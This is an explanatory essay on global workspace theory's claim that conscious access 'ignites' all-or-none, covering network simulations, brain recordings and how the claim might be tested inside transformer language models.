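# Ignition and All-or-None Workspace Entry in Brains and Language Models

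## What ignition is and what an all-or-none test looks for

Global workspace theory tries to explain how a brain full of specialised processes, most of them unconscious, comes to have one thing in mind at a time. The psychologist Bernard Baars set it out in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (2021) traces the name to artificial intelligence, where a global workspace was a short-lived memory that let many specialised programs work on a problem together. Baars thought brains work similarly. Processors for recognising faces, finding one's way or parsing a sentence run side by side, but only one coalition of them at a time gets its output into the workspace, a channel of limited capacity that makes its content available to all the rest. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2026) gives the same picture in his lectures at the Collège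 de France.

Dehaene and his collaborators call the moment when a content enters the workspace "ignition". They claim that a content enters late, amplifies itself as it enters, and enters completely or not at all. For some twenty years this claim was only about brains. In 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported something resembling a workspace inside the company's language model Claude, so the claim can now also be tested in a system that has no neurons and in which information flows quite differently.

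### A word that the brain reads and the person does not see

A word flashed on a screen for 33 milliseconds is visible when shown by itself. If geometrical shapes appear just before and just after it, the word becomes fully invisible, even though it stays on screen for just as long. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) use this example in *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing* to explain masking, the standard laboratory method for keeping a stimulus out of awareness.

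The brain still processes the hidden word extensively. The word speeds up a decision about the same word shown visibly a moment later, even when one copy is in capitals and the other in lower case, so the brain must have recognised the word and not just the shapes of its letters. *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) describes a version with numbers. Volunteers judged whether a visible number was larger or smaller than five, and they answered faster the closer a masked number shown beforehand was to the visible one. When they had to answer "larger" with the right hand, a masked number above five also biased them towards the right hand, and brain recordings showed motor cortex activity before the actual response.

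This has limits. The influence of a masked word typically fades within half a second. People can perform one arithmetic operation on a masked number but can't chain two together, and they generally fail to build strategies on masked information that they readily use when it is visible. In brain scans, masked words activate a word-recognition area in the left occipito-temporal cortex, but visible words activate it far more strongly and also recruit parietal, prefrontal and cingulate regions. In the theory's terms, only the visible word has entered the workspace.

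### From a workspace to a network of neurons

Baars's theory was psychological. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, proposed a physical basis for it. They divided the brain into two computational spaces, a set of specialised processors with mostly local connections and a population of neurons with long-range axons. The latter, called workspace neurons, are scattered over many areas but densest in regions such as the dorsolateral prefrontal and inferior parietal cortex. Top-down signals from these workspace neurons to the processors amplify some inputs and extinguish others. The workspace neurons are so heavily interconnected that only one representation can be active among them at a time. Dehaene and colleagues called this an "all-or-none invasive property" and contrasted it with the specialised processors, where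 several representations can coexist.

In 2001 Dehaene and Naccache also argued that the loop between workspace neurons and processors needs a minimum time to close. Workspace neurons boost the processor that currently carries the content, and its output keeps those neurons active. They therefore expected two thresholds for the duration of a stimulus. Above the first, which is short, the stimulus causes some distinctive neural activity. The loop sustains itself only above the second, the "consciousness threshold", which is considerably longer, and the masked word falls between the two.

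Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, define ignition as the sudden, coherent and exclusive activation of the workspace neurons that code for the current content, while inhibition silences the other workspace neurons. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, list it as the last of three conditions for seeing something. First, neurons in visual areas must represent it explicitly. Second, that representation must be strong enough and last long enough to reach a second, largely parietal and prefrontal stage. Third, the resulting assembly must "ignite" into a self-sustaining state across the brain.

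Some theorists accept broadcasting but reject the claim that it is all-or-none. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared access to fame, which comes in degrees, because a content may influence some processes and never reach others. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* lists cases that seem to favour Dennett. Some visual illusions change what people say about an object's size but not how wide they open their fingers to grasp it, so accurate information about size guides the grasp but not the report. Schwitzgebel notes that defenders of ignition can treat such cases as atypical, because their view allows some entries to have grey areas. He considers the dispute unsettled, with ignition as the dominant version of the theory.

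### Access and felt experience

Ignition is a hypothesis about access, the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action. In a 1995 paper, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access from phenomenal consciousness, or what an experience feels like. Mashour and colleagues adopt the distinction and use "consciousness" to mean conscious access unless they specify otherwise. Dehaene and Naccache have long held the stronger view that global availability is what people experience as a conscious state. Schwitzgebel points to possible mismatches in both directions. People may have a constant background experience of their feet in their shoes without broadcasting it, and the wish to impress colleagues may shape a whole talk without being present in experience from moment to moment. He argues that even a perfect match between broadcasting and experience in humans would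 not establish a match in every possible system. Finding ignition in a language model would not settle whether the model feels anything.

### Four claims inside "all-or-none"

Discussions of ignition often conflate four claims that need different evidence. An experimenter might set a dose x, such as the contrast of an image, and reduce each trial's recording to a single number, the readout r.

- The response curve is steep: r goes from near its floor to near its ceiling over a narrow range of x.
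- The curve has a true jump: at some dose, r approaches one value from below and a different value from above, so that no dose, however finely chosen, produces the values in between.
- The system is bistable: over some range of x it has two stable states under the same input, and its history or random noise decides which one it occupies. Feedback strong enough to maintain activity by itself can produce this. The usual sign is hysteresis, which means that the system switches on at a higher dose than the one at which it switches off again.
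- Responses are bimodal: many trials at one fixed dose give a distribution of r with two peaks and few values between them.

A steep curve does not imply any of the other three. The logistic function, a standard S-shaped curve, shows why:

r(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − θ)))

If the dose runs from 0 to 100, with the midpoint θ at 50 and the steepness k at 0.5, the response rises from 0.08 at a dose of 45 to 0.92 at a dose of 55. This rise is steep but still graded. The response is 0.38 at 49, 0.50 at 50 and 0.62 at 51, and it passes through every value in between without a jump. Each dose produces exactly one response, whether the experimenter approaches it from above or below, so there is no bistability. If the recording equipment adds a little noise, repeated trials at a dose of 50 will form a single cluster around 0.50.

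The same curve can easily look like a switch. An experimenter who tests only doses of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 will measure no intermediate values, because the curve is below 0.01 at 40 and above 0.99 at 60.

A graded system can also produce bimodal responses if noise enters before the steep curve instead of after it. For example, attention may drift, so that a nominal dose of 50 acts like 46 on one trial and 54 on the next. The curve then pushes most of these trials towards the floor or the ceiling. If the effective dose is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, responses at the midpoint form two peaks once kσ exceeds √2, which here means a σ above about 2.8 units. The system still has only one state for each effective dose. Two peaks at threshold therefore do not by themselves establish two stable states, although workspace theorists often cite them as a sign that the brain settles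 into one of two states.

The remaining inferences are also unsafe. A jump does not require bistability. In mixture-of-experts language models, a router sends each piece of text to the highest-scoring few of many parallel sub-networks. Its choice changes abruptly when two scores cross, even though it need not depend on the previous choice. A bistable system can also show only one peak, because if it starts every trial from rest with very little noise, it ends up in the same state every time. Averaging can hide a jump too. If the threshold shifts slightly from trial to trial, the mean of many sharp steps is a smooth S-shaped curve.

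### The five signatures of ignition

Workspace theorists associate ignition with late onset, nonlinearity, self-sustaining activity, wide spread and competition for entry. Some of these signatures are more relevant to all-or-none entry than others.

Late onset means that recordings of seen and unseen stimuli start to differ only about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus appears. Mashour and colleagues report that activity before that point can be fully intact on trials where people see nothing. The delay varies. A distracting second task can postpone access by much more than 300 milliseconds, and a cue given as late as 900 milliseconds after a faint flash can still bring the flash into awareness. "Late" is therefore best understood relative to earlier stages of processing, which matters for language models because their processing can't be compared with the brain's in milliseconds.

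Nonlinearity means that late activity does not grow in proportion to the stimulus. The four claims are easiest to confuse here, because a curve that is steep but not all-or-none is also nonlinear. Dehaene and Changeux are fairly careful, writing that conscious perception can be all-or-none "in some paradigms".

Self-sustaining activity continues after the stimulus that caused it is gone. In the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region that contains face-selective cells, a briefly shown face triggers about 50 milliseconds of firing when it is masked and up to 350 milliseconds when it is not. But duration alone doesn't reliably indicate ignition, because Mashour and colleagues also describe unseen stimuli whose traces last more than a second, decaying slowly without igniting.

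Some of the evidence that activity spreads widely comes from Gaillard and colleagues, who recorded from electrodes inside the brains of ten patients with epilepsy. According to Dehaene and Changeux's summary, visible words affected late activity at 68.8% of the sites and masked words at 24.4%. Doctors had chosen the sites for clinical reasons, so they are not a random sample of cortex. A graded signal can also travel far, so wide spread is compatible with Dennett's picture too.

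Contents compete to enter the workspace because its capacity is limited. People absorbed in one task may fail to see a person in a gorilla suit, and someone who has just noticed one target often misses a second that follows within a few hundred milliseconds. These failures show that contents interfere with each other, but not that the winning content enters all at once, because two contents could also share the limited capacity unequally.

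### What a transformer does with a text

Almost all current large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each position, a layer computes an update F(h) from the vector h and adds it, giving h + F(h). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It is the main channel through which an early layer can pass information to a later one.

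Within a layer, attention gives each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it, and the model computes the weights afresh for each text. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. During a single pass, no information travels from a later layer back to an earlier one.

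To find out what a vector contains, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activations. A common kind computes a weighted sum s of the numbers in the vector and converts it to a probability with the same logistic function as above. If s rises in even steps from −5 to 5, the probability rises steeply from below 1% to above 99%, so the logistic function can make a gradual change look like ignition. Looking for ignition in s itself is safer because it avoids this distortion.

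Anthropic's candidate for a workspace is the J-space, a set of internal directions that the model is disposed to put into words. At Anthropic's invitation, two of the theory's architects commented in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). They found many parallels but wrote that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They described an experiment that they considered decisive. Researchers would show a model that accepts images the same picture at many levels of contrast and check whether its J-space representations switch on at a threshold while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. They would then hold the picture exactly at the threshold and check whether the distribution of J-space activity across runs has two peaks. Dehaene and Naccache also suggested asking the model to hold two concepts in mind at once, to see whether one impedes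 the other.

The contrast experiment could show that the curve is steep without showing that it jumps. The search for two peaks has a different problem. The same input to the same network gives the same activations, so the experimenter has to vary something between runs, and that variation may itself produce the peaks. This leaves open what we would need to observe to say that a content enters a language model's workspace all at once.

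## How a simulated network settles into one of two states

Workspace theorists expect all-or-none entry in the brain because they think workspace neurons excite one another in loops. A strong enough loop can settle into either a quiet or an active state under the same input. Theorists can write this mechanism as equations and simulate it to check what it implies and how much of the theory it supports.

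### How feedback makes a weak signal last

When a faint image excites some neurons in visual cortex, they excite a higher area, which excites them in return, and both groups fire more.

The outcome depends on the loop's gain, which is how much extra activity comes back for each unit of extra activity that goes in. If less comes back than went in, the loop boosts the signal by a limited amount, and activity fades when the image disappears. If more comes back, activity grows until the neurons approach their maximum firing rate. By then the loop may supply enough excitation to keep them active after the image is gone.

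The growing activity also recruits the inhibition that silences other contents, so a rival needs a stronger stimulus to get its own loop going.

### A single unit that excites itself

One equation is enough to show the effect of feedback. Let x, a number between 0 and 1, be the average activity of a population of neurons that excites itself:

dx/dt = −x + σ(wx + I − θ)

Here σ is the same logistic function as before, with a steepness of 1 and its midpoint at 0. The term −x makes activity decay when nothing drives it. I is the external input, w is the strength of the feedback, and θ sets how much total input the unit needs to become active. Time is measured in units of the decay time.

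The unit is at rest when dx/dt = 0, so that x = σ(wx + I − θ). Solving this for the input gives

I = θ − wx + ln(x / (1 − x))

and the slope of this curve is

dI/dx = 1 / (x(1 − x)) − w

The product x(1 − x) is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 1/4, so the first term is always at least 4. If w is below 4, the slope is positive everywhere, so more activity always goes with more input and each input has exactly one resting state. If w is above 4, the slope is negative around x = 0.5, and some inputs have three resting states. The middle one is unstable because a small increase in x there raises the feedback by more than it raises the decay, so activity keeps rising.

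With θ = 5.5, the resting states for weak and strong feedback are as follows.

| Input I | w = 3 | w = 8, quiet | w = 8, unstable | w = 8, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.10 | none | none | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.50 | none | none | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.90 | none | none | 0.999 |

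The unit with w = 3 is graded. Its activity rises smoothly from 0.10 to 0.90 as the input rises from 3 to 5, and it takes the same values as the input falls.

The unit with w = 8 behaves differently. As the input I rises slowly from zero, activity rises to about 0.15. When I passes 2.57, the quiet state and the unstable state meet and vanish, and activity jumps to 0.99. Lowering I back to 2.5 doesn't switch the unit off, because the active state still exists there. Activity falls back only when I drops below 0.43. The unit is bistable between these two switching points, and the gap between them is hysteresis. Setting the slope to zero gives the turning points, where x(1 − x) = 1/8 and hence x = 0.146 and x = 0.854. Mathematicians call a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states a bifurcation.

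Feedback also steepens the response of a unit with only one resting state. At the midpoint, the slope of activity against input is 1 / (4 − w), which is 0.25 without feedback, 1 at w = 3 and 10 at w = 3.9. An experimenter could therefore find strong feedback and a very steep response in a system that never jumps. Feedback also prolongs activity in such a unit. At w = 3 and I = 4, a small disturbance takes four times as long to fade as it would without feedback, but it still fades completely.

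### Brief stimuli, noise and rivals

The unit with w = 8 can stay active after a stimulus ends only if some input remains, because at I = 0 it has only the quiet state. In this example, the background input is a constant 1.5, and a stimulus temporarily raises the input to 4. During the stimulus, activity starts at 0.02 and takes about 1.5 time units to reach the unstable state at 0.5. If the stimulus lasts 1.4 units, activity reaches about 0.47, then falls back to 0.02. If it lasts 1.6 units, activity reaches about 0.55 and keeps rising after the stimulus ends to 0.98, where it stays.

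Noise makes the outcome vary between trials with the same stimulus. Suppose that by the time the stimulus ends, noise has spread the values of x into a normal distribution, with a single peak at 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Once the input is back at 1.5, x rises in trials where it was above 0.5 and falls in trials where it was below, so the later readout has two peaks, near 0.02 and 0.98, with half of the trials in each. A somewhat stronger stimulus that shifts the average to 0.6 sends 84% of trials to the active state, which changes the sizes of the two peaks but not their positions.

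Two trials that start at 0.49 and 0.51 are less than 0.06 apart after one time unit but more than 0.3 apart after three, so feedback can produce a late difference between trials that looked almost identical early on. In a graded unit with w = 3 and I = 4, the same two trials would converge towards 0.5.

Modeling competition requires a second unit. Suppose each unit has w = 8 and a background input of 1.5, and each subtracts twice its own activity from the other's input. A sustained stimulus of 1.2 raises the second unit's input to 2.7, which is enough to switch that unit on if the first is quiet. If the first unit is already active at 0.98, the second unit's input is only about 0.74 and its activity stays near 0.01.

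### Simulations of the workspace

In *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data during conscious perception* (2003), Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux built long-distance excitation between areas and inhibition between competing contents into a network of simulated neurons. The network reproduced the attentional blink, the tendency to miss a second target soon after noticing a first one. A stimulus that ignited the network produced activity lasting 200 to 300 milliseconds, during which a second stimulus often failed to ignite it.

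In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) extended this model to study activity that arises without a stimulus. Their network has four areas in a hierarchy and two competing contents. Each content has one column of 120 neurons per area, 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory. Excitation travels upwards through fast AMPA receptors and back down through slower NMDA receptors. The downward connections reach every lower area and are twice as strong between columns that code for the same content.

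Dehaene and Changeux first tested a column by itself. Its raised firing ended soon after the stimulus did, despite its internal loops. In the full network, very brief stimuli sent only a short burst of activity up the hierarchy, but stimuli longer than a critical duration also set off a second, longer burst as the higher areas excited the lower ones. When they disabled the downward connections, the first burst remained but the second disappeared. Weakening these connections raised the critical duration. The loop between areas was therefore necessary for ignition in this network.

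They then ran 100 trials with the same 15-millisecond stimulus, close to the threshold. Firing during the later window, 75 to 225 milliseconds after the stimulus, was bimodal, and the average signals of ignited and failed trials separated sharply at about 110 milliseconds. This version of the model had no random noise. The trials differed because the stimulus arrived at different points in the network's spontaneous oscillations, and ignition was more likely when the neurons were already close to firing. The outcome would have seemed random to an observer who measured only the stimulus and the response.

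Ignition in the network also depended on background input, as it does in the single unit. Dehaene and Changeux used one current to represent the chemical signals that keep the brain awake. When this current was high, a 5-millisecond stimulus could ignite the network. As the current was reduced, ignition took a stimulus of 15 milliseconds, then more than 30, until even long and intense stimuli failed. When the current was raised above the level at which 5 milliseconds was enough, the network ignited spontaneously, starting from the top of the hierarchy. A stimulus that arrived during such an episode produced only the short upward wave. They compare this with inattentional blindness, such as overlooking the person in the gorilla suit.

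The network's ignited state is metastable, not fully stable, meaning that it sustains itself for a while and then collapses. Its neurons become less excitable as they fire, which ends the ignited state after 200 to 300 milliseconds. Without this effect, activity continued more or less indefinitely. Dehaene and Changeux say that the exact duration of the ignited state depends on their choice of parameters.

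Dehaene and Changeux's model also contains a bifurcation that isn't all-or-none. As the wakefulness current rises, spontaneous oscillations appear at a definite threshold, but their size grows continuously from zero. They contrast this with ignition, which they describe as a sudden jump in firing rate and synchrony. So proving that a system passes through a bifurcation would not establish that its response jumps.

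### A model built on the wiring of the macaque brain

*A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of 40 areas of the macaque cortex. It uses measured connections, which addresses the worry that designers of such small networks draw the hierarchy by hand. Anatomists measured the strength of each connection by injecting a tracer into one area and counting the labelled neurons in others. Each modelled area has two excitatory populations and one inhibitory one. Areas whose neurons have more dendritic spines, the small protrusions that receive most excitatory input, get stronger excitation. The researchers had spine counts for 24 of the areas and estimated the rest from each area's place in the hierarchy.

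They injected a weak current into the primary visual cortex, V1, for 50 milliseconds. Activity in V1 grew roughly in proportion to the current and soon returned to baseline. In area 9/46d of the prefrontal cortex, activity reached a high level after about 200 milliseconds and stayed there in some trials, but sank back in others. The researchers counted a trial as detected if this area kept firing above 15 spikes per second. The strength of the stimulus did not affect the high level itself, but it did affect the share of trials that reached it, as in the single unit. With the stimulus and all parameters fixed, detected and missed trials differed only in their random noise.

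To find out why, Klatzmann and colleagues reduced the model to one area with one excitatory and one inhibitory population. Before the stimulus, this area has a quiet state, an active state with excitation near 0.5 and an unstable state near 0.2. The stimulus removes the quiet state, so activity starts to climb towards the active one. When the stimulus ends, the quiet state returns, and activity continues to the active state if it has passed the unstable state or falls back to the quiet state if it hasn't. They call this a dynamic bifurcation because the resting states change during the trial. The single unit with w = 8 goes through the same sequence when its input rises from 1.5 to 4 and falls back.

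The researchers did not obtain bistability from the wiring alone. They explicitly fitted the model so that area 9/46d would be bistable, and they searched through settings for which receptors and cell types the long-distance connections use. The search produced three regimes:

- activity returns to baseline everywhere;
- activity persists across the whole cortex, including sensory areas;
- activity persists only in a network of association areas.

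They adopted the last regime because it best matched recordings from animals. In that regime, the measured wiring produced bifurcation dynamics in about 17 areas, mostly in frontal and parietal cortex. They had not fitted this result, and it is more informative than the two states in 9/46d.

In the regime that matched the recordings, the model also predicted that the share of excitation carried by NMDA receptors would fall from sensory to association areas, with a correlation of −0.71 between this share and an area's place in the hierarchy. The other two regimes lacked this gradient. Receptor measurements from macaque cortex showed the same trend, with a correlation of −0.81. The agreement is less surprising because earlier anatomical studies had already found the trend in humans, but the researchers had not set the gradient by hand. When they adjusted the model to match the measured receptor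 densities, association areas still ignited and sensory areas still did not.

Klatzmann and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the layers of the cortex, the different types of inhibitory cell, the time signals take to travel along axons, and all structures below the cortex. The last omission matters because it excludes the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. The 2005 model included the thalamus, and Dehaene describes ignition as a state of the thalamus and cortex together in *L’ignition, une signature cérébrale de l’accès à la conscience*, a lecture from his 2025–2026 course.

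### What feedback explains and what it leaves open

Local feedback alone can produce most of the all-or-none signature. The single unit's activity jumps, shows hysteresis, persists after a brief stimulus and falls into two groups across trials, yet the unit broadcasts nothing. A small patch of visual cortex with strong enough internal loops could do the same. This matters for a dispute with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who proposed that loops within visual areas may be sufficient for a form of awareness that people cannot report. In the 2005 simulation, a single column could not sustain its own activity, but Dehaene and Changeux note that this holds for the parameter values they used. Stronger local loops could have made the column bistable, so the simulation doesn't show that ignition in a real brain requires long-distance loops.

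Other predictions need wide connections as well. Only long-distance excitation can switch on distant areas almost together and make one content available to many processors. Competition requires inhibition, and it can explain why a thought can block an unrelated image only if the two share a network. Feedback partly explains lateness, because it makes trials diverge slowly near the unstable state, but a figure such as 200 milliseconds depends on the receptors, the delays and the number of areas along the path.

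Wide connections do not guarantee two states either. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) tested the prediction on recordings from people listening for faint vowels. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, they write that reciprocal coupling within the workspace naturally yields a bifurcation, but this is true only if the coupling is strong enough. The unit with w = 3 also excites itself and stays graded, and the macaque model had reciprocal connections in the regime where all activity returned to baseline. Loops in an anatomical diagram therefore don't show that a network has two states, although their absence would rule out this mechanism, as it does within a single pass of a transformer.

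The simulations show that a network with plausible neurons and connections can ignite, but not that the brain ignites by the same mechanism. Their designers chose or searched for parameters that reproduced known recordings, and a different mechanism might reproduce those recordings too. Klatzmann and colleagues accept this and say that finding another dynamic mechanism for ignition could refute their account. They add that their model might explain these activity patterns even if the patterns turned out to be unrelated to conscious access.

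*Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception* (Baria, Maniscalco and He, 2017) offers a possible alternative, in which seen and unseen stimuli set off different paths of changing brain activity. Small differences in the brain's state before the stimulus leave activity on the same path, but large ones can switch it to another. Trials would then fall into two groups without activity having to settle into either of two resting states. Dehaene now similarly describes ignition as the fast divergence of two trajectories. He calls the all-or-none separation of conscious and unconscious trials true only as a first approximation, since an unseen stimulus may pass through nearly all the same stages more weakly and briefly.

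Sweeping the input slowly up and down could help decide between these accounts, because a system with only one resting state for each input shows no hysteresis if the change is slow enough. The 2005 and 2025 simulations used brief stimuli. A slow sweep would also be hard to interpret in the 2005 network, because its neurons tire and this ends the ignited state even if the input is constant.

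## Averaged brain responses near the threshold of awareness

In the simulations, early activity grew with the stimulus, and late activity either surged or died away. To look for the same pattern in real brains, experimenters show a barely visible stimulus hundreds of times and average the recordings, because unrelated activity obscures the response to a single showing.

### A digit hidden by letters

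Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, flashed a digit (1, 4, 6 or 9) for 16 milliseconds at one of four places on a screen. Four letters then appeared around that place for 250 milliseconds and masked the digit. The digit's visibility depended only on the delay between its onset and that of the letters, which was 16, 33, 50, 66, 83 or 100 milliseconds, in random order. Some trials showed the letters alone. Twelve volunteers each completed 592 trials while 128 electrodes recorded from their scalps.

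After each trial, the volunteers said whether the digit was larger or smaller than five, then moved a cursor along a 21-position scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility". The ratings clustered at the two ends, with few around 25% of the scale, so the researchers counted everything above 25% as seen. By this standard, people saw a digit on 0.3% of the trials without one and on 97.4% of the trials with the longest delay. The share of seen trials rose fastest between 33 and 66 milliseconds, and the midpoint of the fitted curve was 43.9 milliseconds on average. Accuracy in comparing the digit with five followed a similar curve, with a midpoint of 40.8 milliseconds. But at delays of 50 and 66 milliseconds, people compared the digit with five better than chance even when they rated it as not seen.

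### Early waves and a late one

An averaged scalp recording is a series of positive and negative waves. Researchers label them P and N and number them roughly in order. The letters on the screen also produce waves, so Del Cul and colleagues subtracted the average response to the letters alone, which left five waves evoked by the digit.

Two early components, the P1a and the N1, hardly depended on the delay, so masking left them almost intact. Two others, the P1b and the N2, grew as the delay grew. Only the last, the P3, followed the S-shaped curve of the visibility reports. It peaked at about 370 milliseconds, but recordings for different delays already separated sharply at 270 to 300 milliseconds. Source reconstruction placed this late activity in frontal, parietal and temporal cortex on both sides of the brain, together with a second burst in visual areas. The researchers advise caution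 about these locations because many patterns of cortical activity can produce the same scalp recording.

In his 2026 lectures, Dehaene still presents this experiment as early, linear accumulation of evidence followed by late, nonlinear ignition. "Linear" slightly simplifies the result, because the early waves that depended on the delay rose quickly up to about 50 milliseconds and then levelled off. The P3 rose most steeply at the middle delays. To test this, the researchers took the rise between 33 and 66 milliseconds and subtracted the rises from 16 to 33 and from 66 to 83. The result is about zero for a straight line and positive for a curve that is steepest in the middle, and it was significantly positive only for the P3.

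A graded curve can also pass this test. For example, a logistic function with its midpoint at 44 milliseconds and a steepness of 0.15 per millisecond rises by 0.80 over the middle interval and by 0.18 over the two outer intervals combined. Smaller steps between delays would have helped to distinguish a steep rise from a jump, but the screen refreshed 60 times a second, so the delays had to be at least about 17 milliseconds apart.

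The researchers also compared seen and unseen trials at the same delay of 50 milliseconds. In the nine volunteers who had enough trials of both kinds, the average responses were the same until about 270 milliseconds, after which the seen digits produced a larger P3. No other wave differed significantly. This comparison is better evidence that the late wave accompanies seeing, because the stimulus was identical. However, unseen digits also produced a larger late response than the letters alone. Del Cul and colleagues describe this as partial P3-like activity, which seeing then amplifies.

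Several of the statistical results were weak, and the researchers made many comparisons. They consider a false positive unlikely because both analyses pointed to the P3 and they had predicted this result. They also cite an experiment by van Aalderen and colleagues that used a mask that makes visibility fall and then rise as the delay increases. Magnetic recordings between 290 and 390 milliseconds followed the same U-shape, which would not happen if the response only grew with the delay. The timing also agrees with the recordings from inside patients' brains in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, where the processing of masked words occurred mostly within the first 300 milliseconds.

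The late wave might still reflect the preparation of a report. Del Cul and colleagues accept that a task without reports could reveal conscious perception without the late wave. Cohen et al. (2024) varied visibility in small steps and included a condition in which people reported nothing. They explain that a signal that reflects awareness should split in the same way as the reports do, even when nobody has to give one.

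### Why an average cannot decide

If half the trials at some delay produce a full late response and half produce none, the mean is half the full response, just as it would be if every trial produced a half-sized response. At every other delay, too, the same mean could come from full ignition on a share of the trials or from a graded response on all of them. The S-shaped curve of the P3 therefore fits both accounts equally well.

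Sorting trials by what people report doesn't necessarily help. Suppose late responses come in four equally common sizes, and a person reports seeing the digit whenever the response exceeds 0.5. Or suppose the response is 0 on half of the trials and 1 on the other half, but the report is wrong on 30% of trials.

| Account | Single trials | Overall mean | Mean when "seen" | Mean when "unseen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
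| Graded | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Two states, 30% of reports wrong | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The partial P3 to unseen digits could mean that every unseen digit produced a small response or that a few produced a large one.

The averages for seen and unseen trials also depend on how strong an impression people need before they say they saw something. If the cut-off in the graded case moves from 0.5 to 0.7, the mean for unseen trials rises from 0.3 to 0.4 even though the brain responses are the same. Reviewers of *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness’* summarise simulations and scalp recordings in which such shifts distorted the comparison of seen and unseen trials. They consider it unresolved how far to trust people's reports of what they saw.

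Differences between people also blur the curve. The midpoints of Del Cul's volunteers had a standard deviation of 10.5 milliseconds. Even if each volunteer had switched from never seeing to always seeing at a single delay of their own, the group's curve would have climbed gradually. If the midpoints were normally distributed, it would have risen from 16% seen at 33 milliseconds to 84% at 54.

Del Cul and colleagues suggest that the earlier waves reflect a gradual process and the P3 reflects its binary outcome, but they call this idea speculative. An average response of 0.5 could come from half the trials at 0 and half at 1, or from every trial at 0.5. Before any recording noise, the variance across trials is 0.25 in the first case and zero in the second. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* therefore compares models of single trials.

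### Where a faint stimulus gets lost

Van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold for conscious report*, recorded from electrodes inside the brains of monkeys, which removes most of the uncertainty about where the signals come from. They measured the firing of small groups of neurons in V1, the higher visual area V4 and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. On half of the trials, a faint circle appeared for 50 milliseconds. After a 450-millisecond delay, the monkey looked at where the circle had been, or at a grey dot if it had seen nothing. The monkeys wrongly reported a circle on 5 to 10% of the trials without one.

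The researchers called a contrast difficult if the monkeys detected it less than 40% of the time, easy if they detected it more than 80% of the time, and intermediate otherwise. For each area, they divided the average activity on missed trials by the average activity on detected trials of the same contrast, and called the result the miss fraction. A miss fraction of 100% would mean that the area responded as strongly when the monkey missed the circle as when it detected it.

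For difficult circles, the miss fraction was 46% in V1 and 14% in V4, so most of the signal was lost before reaching the prefrontal cortex. The signal from easy circles got further on missed trials, with a miss fraction that was still 83% in V4 but fell to 22% in the prefrontal cortex. For intermediate circles, the miss fraction fell from 62% to 33% between the same two areas.

V4 responded at least as strongly to easy circles that the monkey missed as to difficult circles that it detected, so V4 activity didn't determine the report. Prefrontal activity was higher for detected than for missed circles at every contrast, and van Vugt and colleagues conclude that it predicted the report more categorically. But the prefrontal neurons they recorded help to plan eye movements, and the monkey had to choose between two places to look, so the choice itself may have produced much of the difference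 between detected and missed circles. A miss fraction of 22% is also an average, so it could come from a weak prefrontal response on every missed trial or a strong one on a few.

To test whether signals get lost on the way, the researchers bypassed the eyes and sent five electrical pulses directly into V1. The monkeys reported the resulting flash of light with the same eye movement. The miss fraction in V4 was 16% for weak currents, 42% for intermediate ones and 83% for strong ones. Signals from weak currents thus often failed to get from V1 to V4, while those from strong currents usually reached V4 and were lost later.

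Part of the variation was already there before the circle appeared. Pupil size, brain rhythms, the level of firing and the time the monkey took to start a trial together weakly predicted whether it would detect the circle, scoring just under 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of these fluctuations raised firing in general and made false alarms more likely, while others improved the transmission of the signal to higher areas. The same contrast therefore varied in effective strength from trial to trial, so two peaks in the distribution of responses would not have proved that there were two states.

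### A threshold with or without two states

Signal detection theory, the standard account of such tasks, can explain hits, misses and false alarms without ignition. In this account, a stimulus adds to a fluctuating internal signal, which can take any value, and the observer reports the stimulus when the signal exceeds a threshold. Van Vugt and colleagues combined this account with workspace theory by proposing that the threshold is the amount of activity needed for ignition.

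The model has one variable for each of five stages, namely the thalamic relay for vision, V1, V4, parietal cortex and frontal cortex. Each variable drifts back to its resting level after random noise pushes it away. Signals travel forward and backward between the stages, and the parietal and frontal stages excite each other so strongly that activity above a certain level sustains itself. The simulated detection rate rose with contrast, as it did in the monkeys, and signals from faint stimuli tended to be lost at earlier stages than signals from stronger ones. After ignition, feedback slightly raised activity in V1 and V4, and the recordings showed a similar rise.

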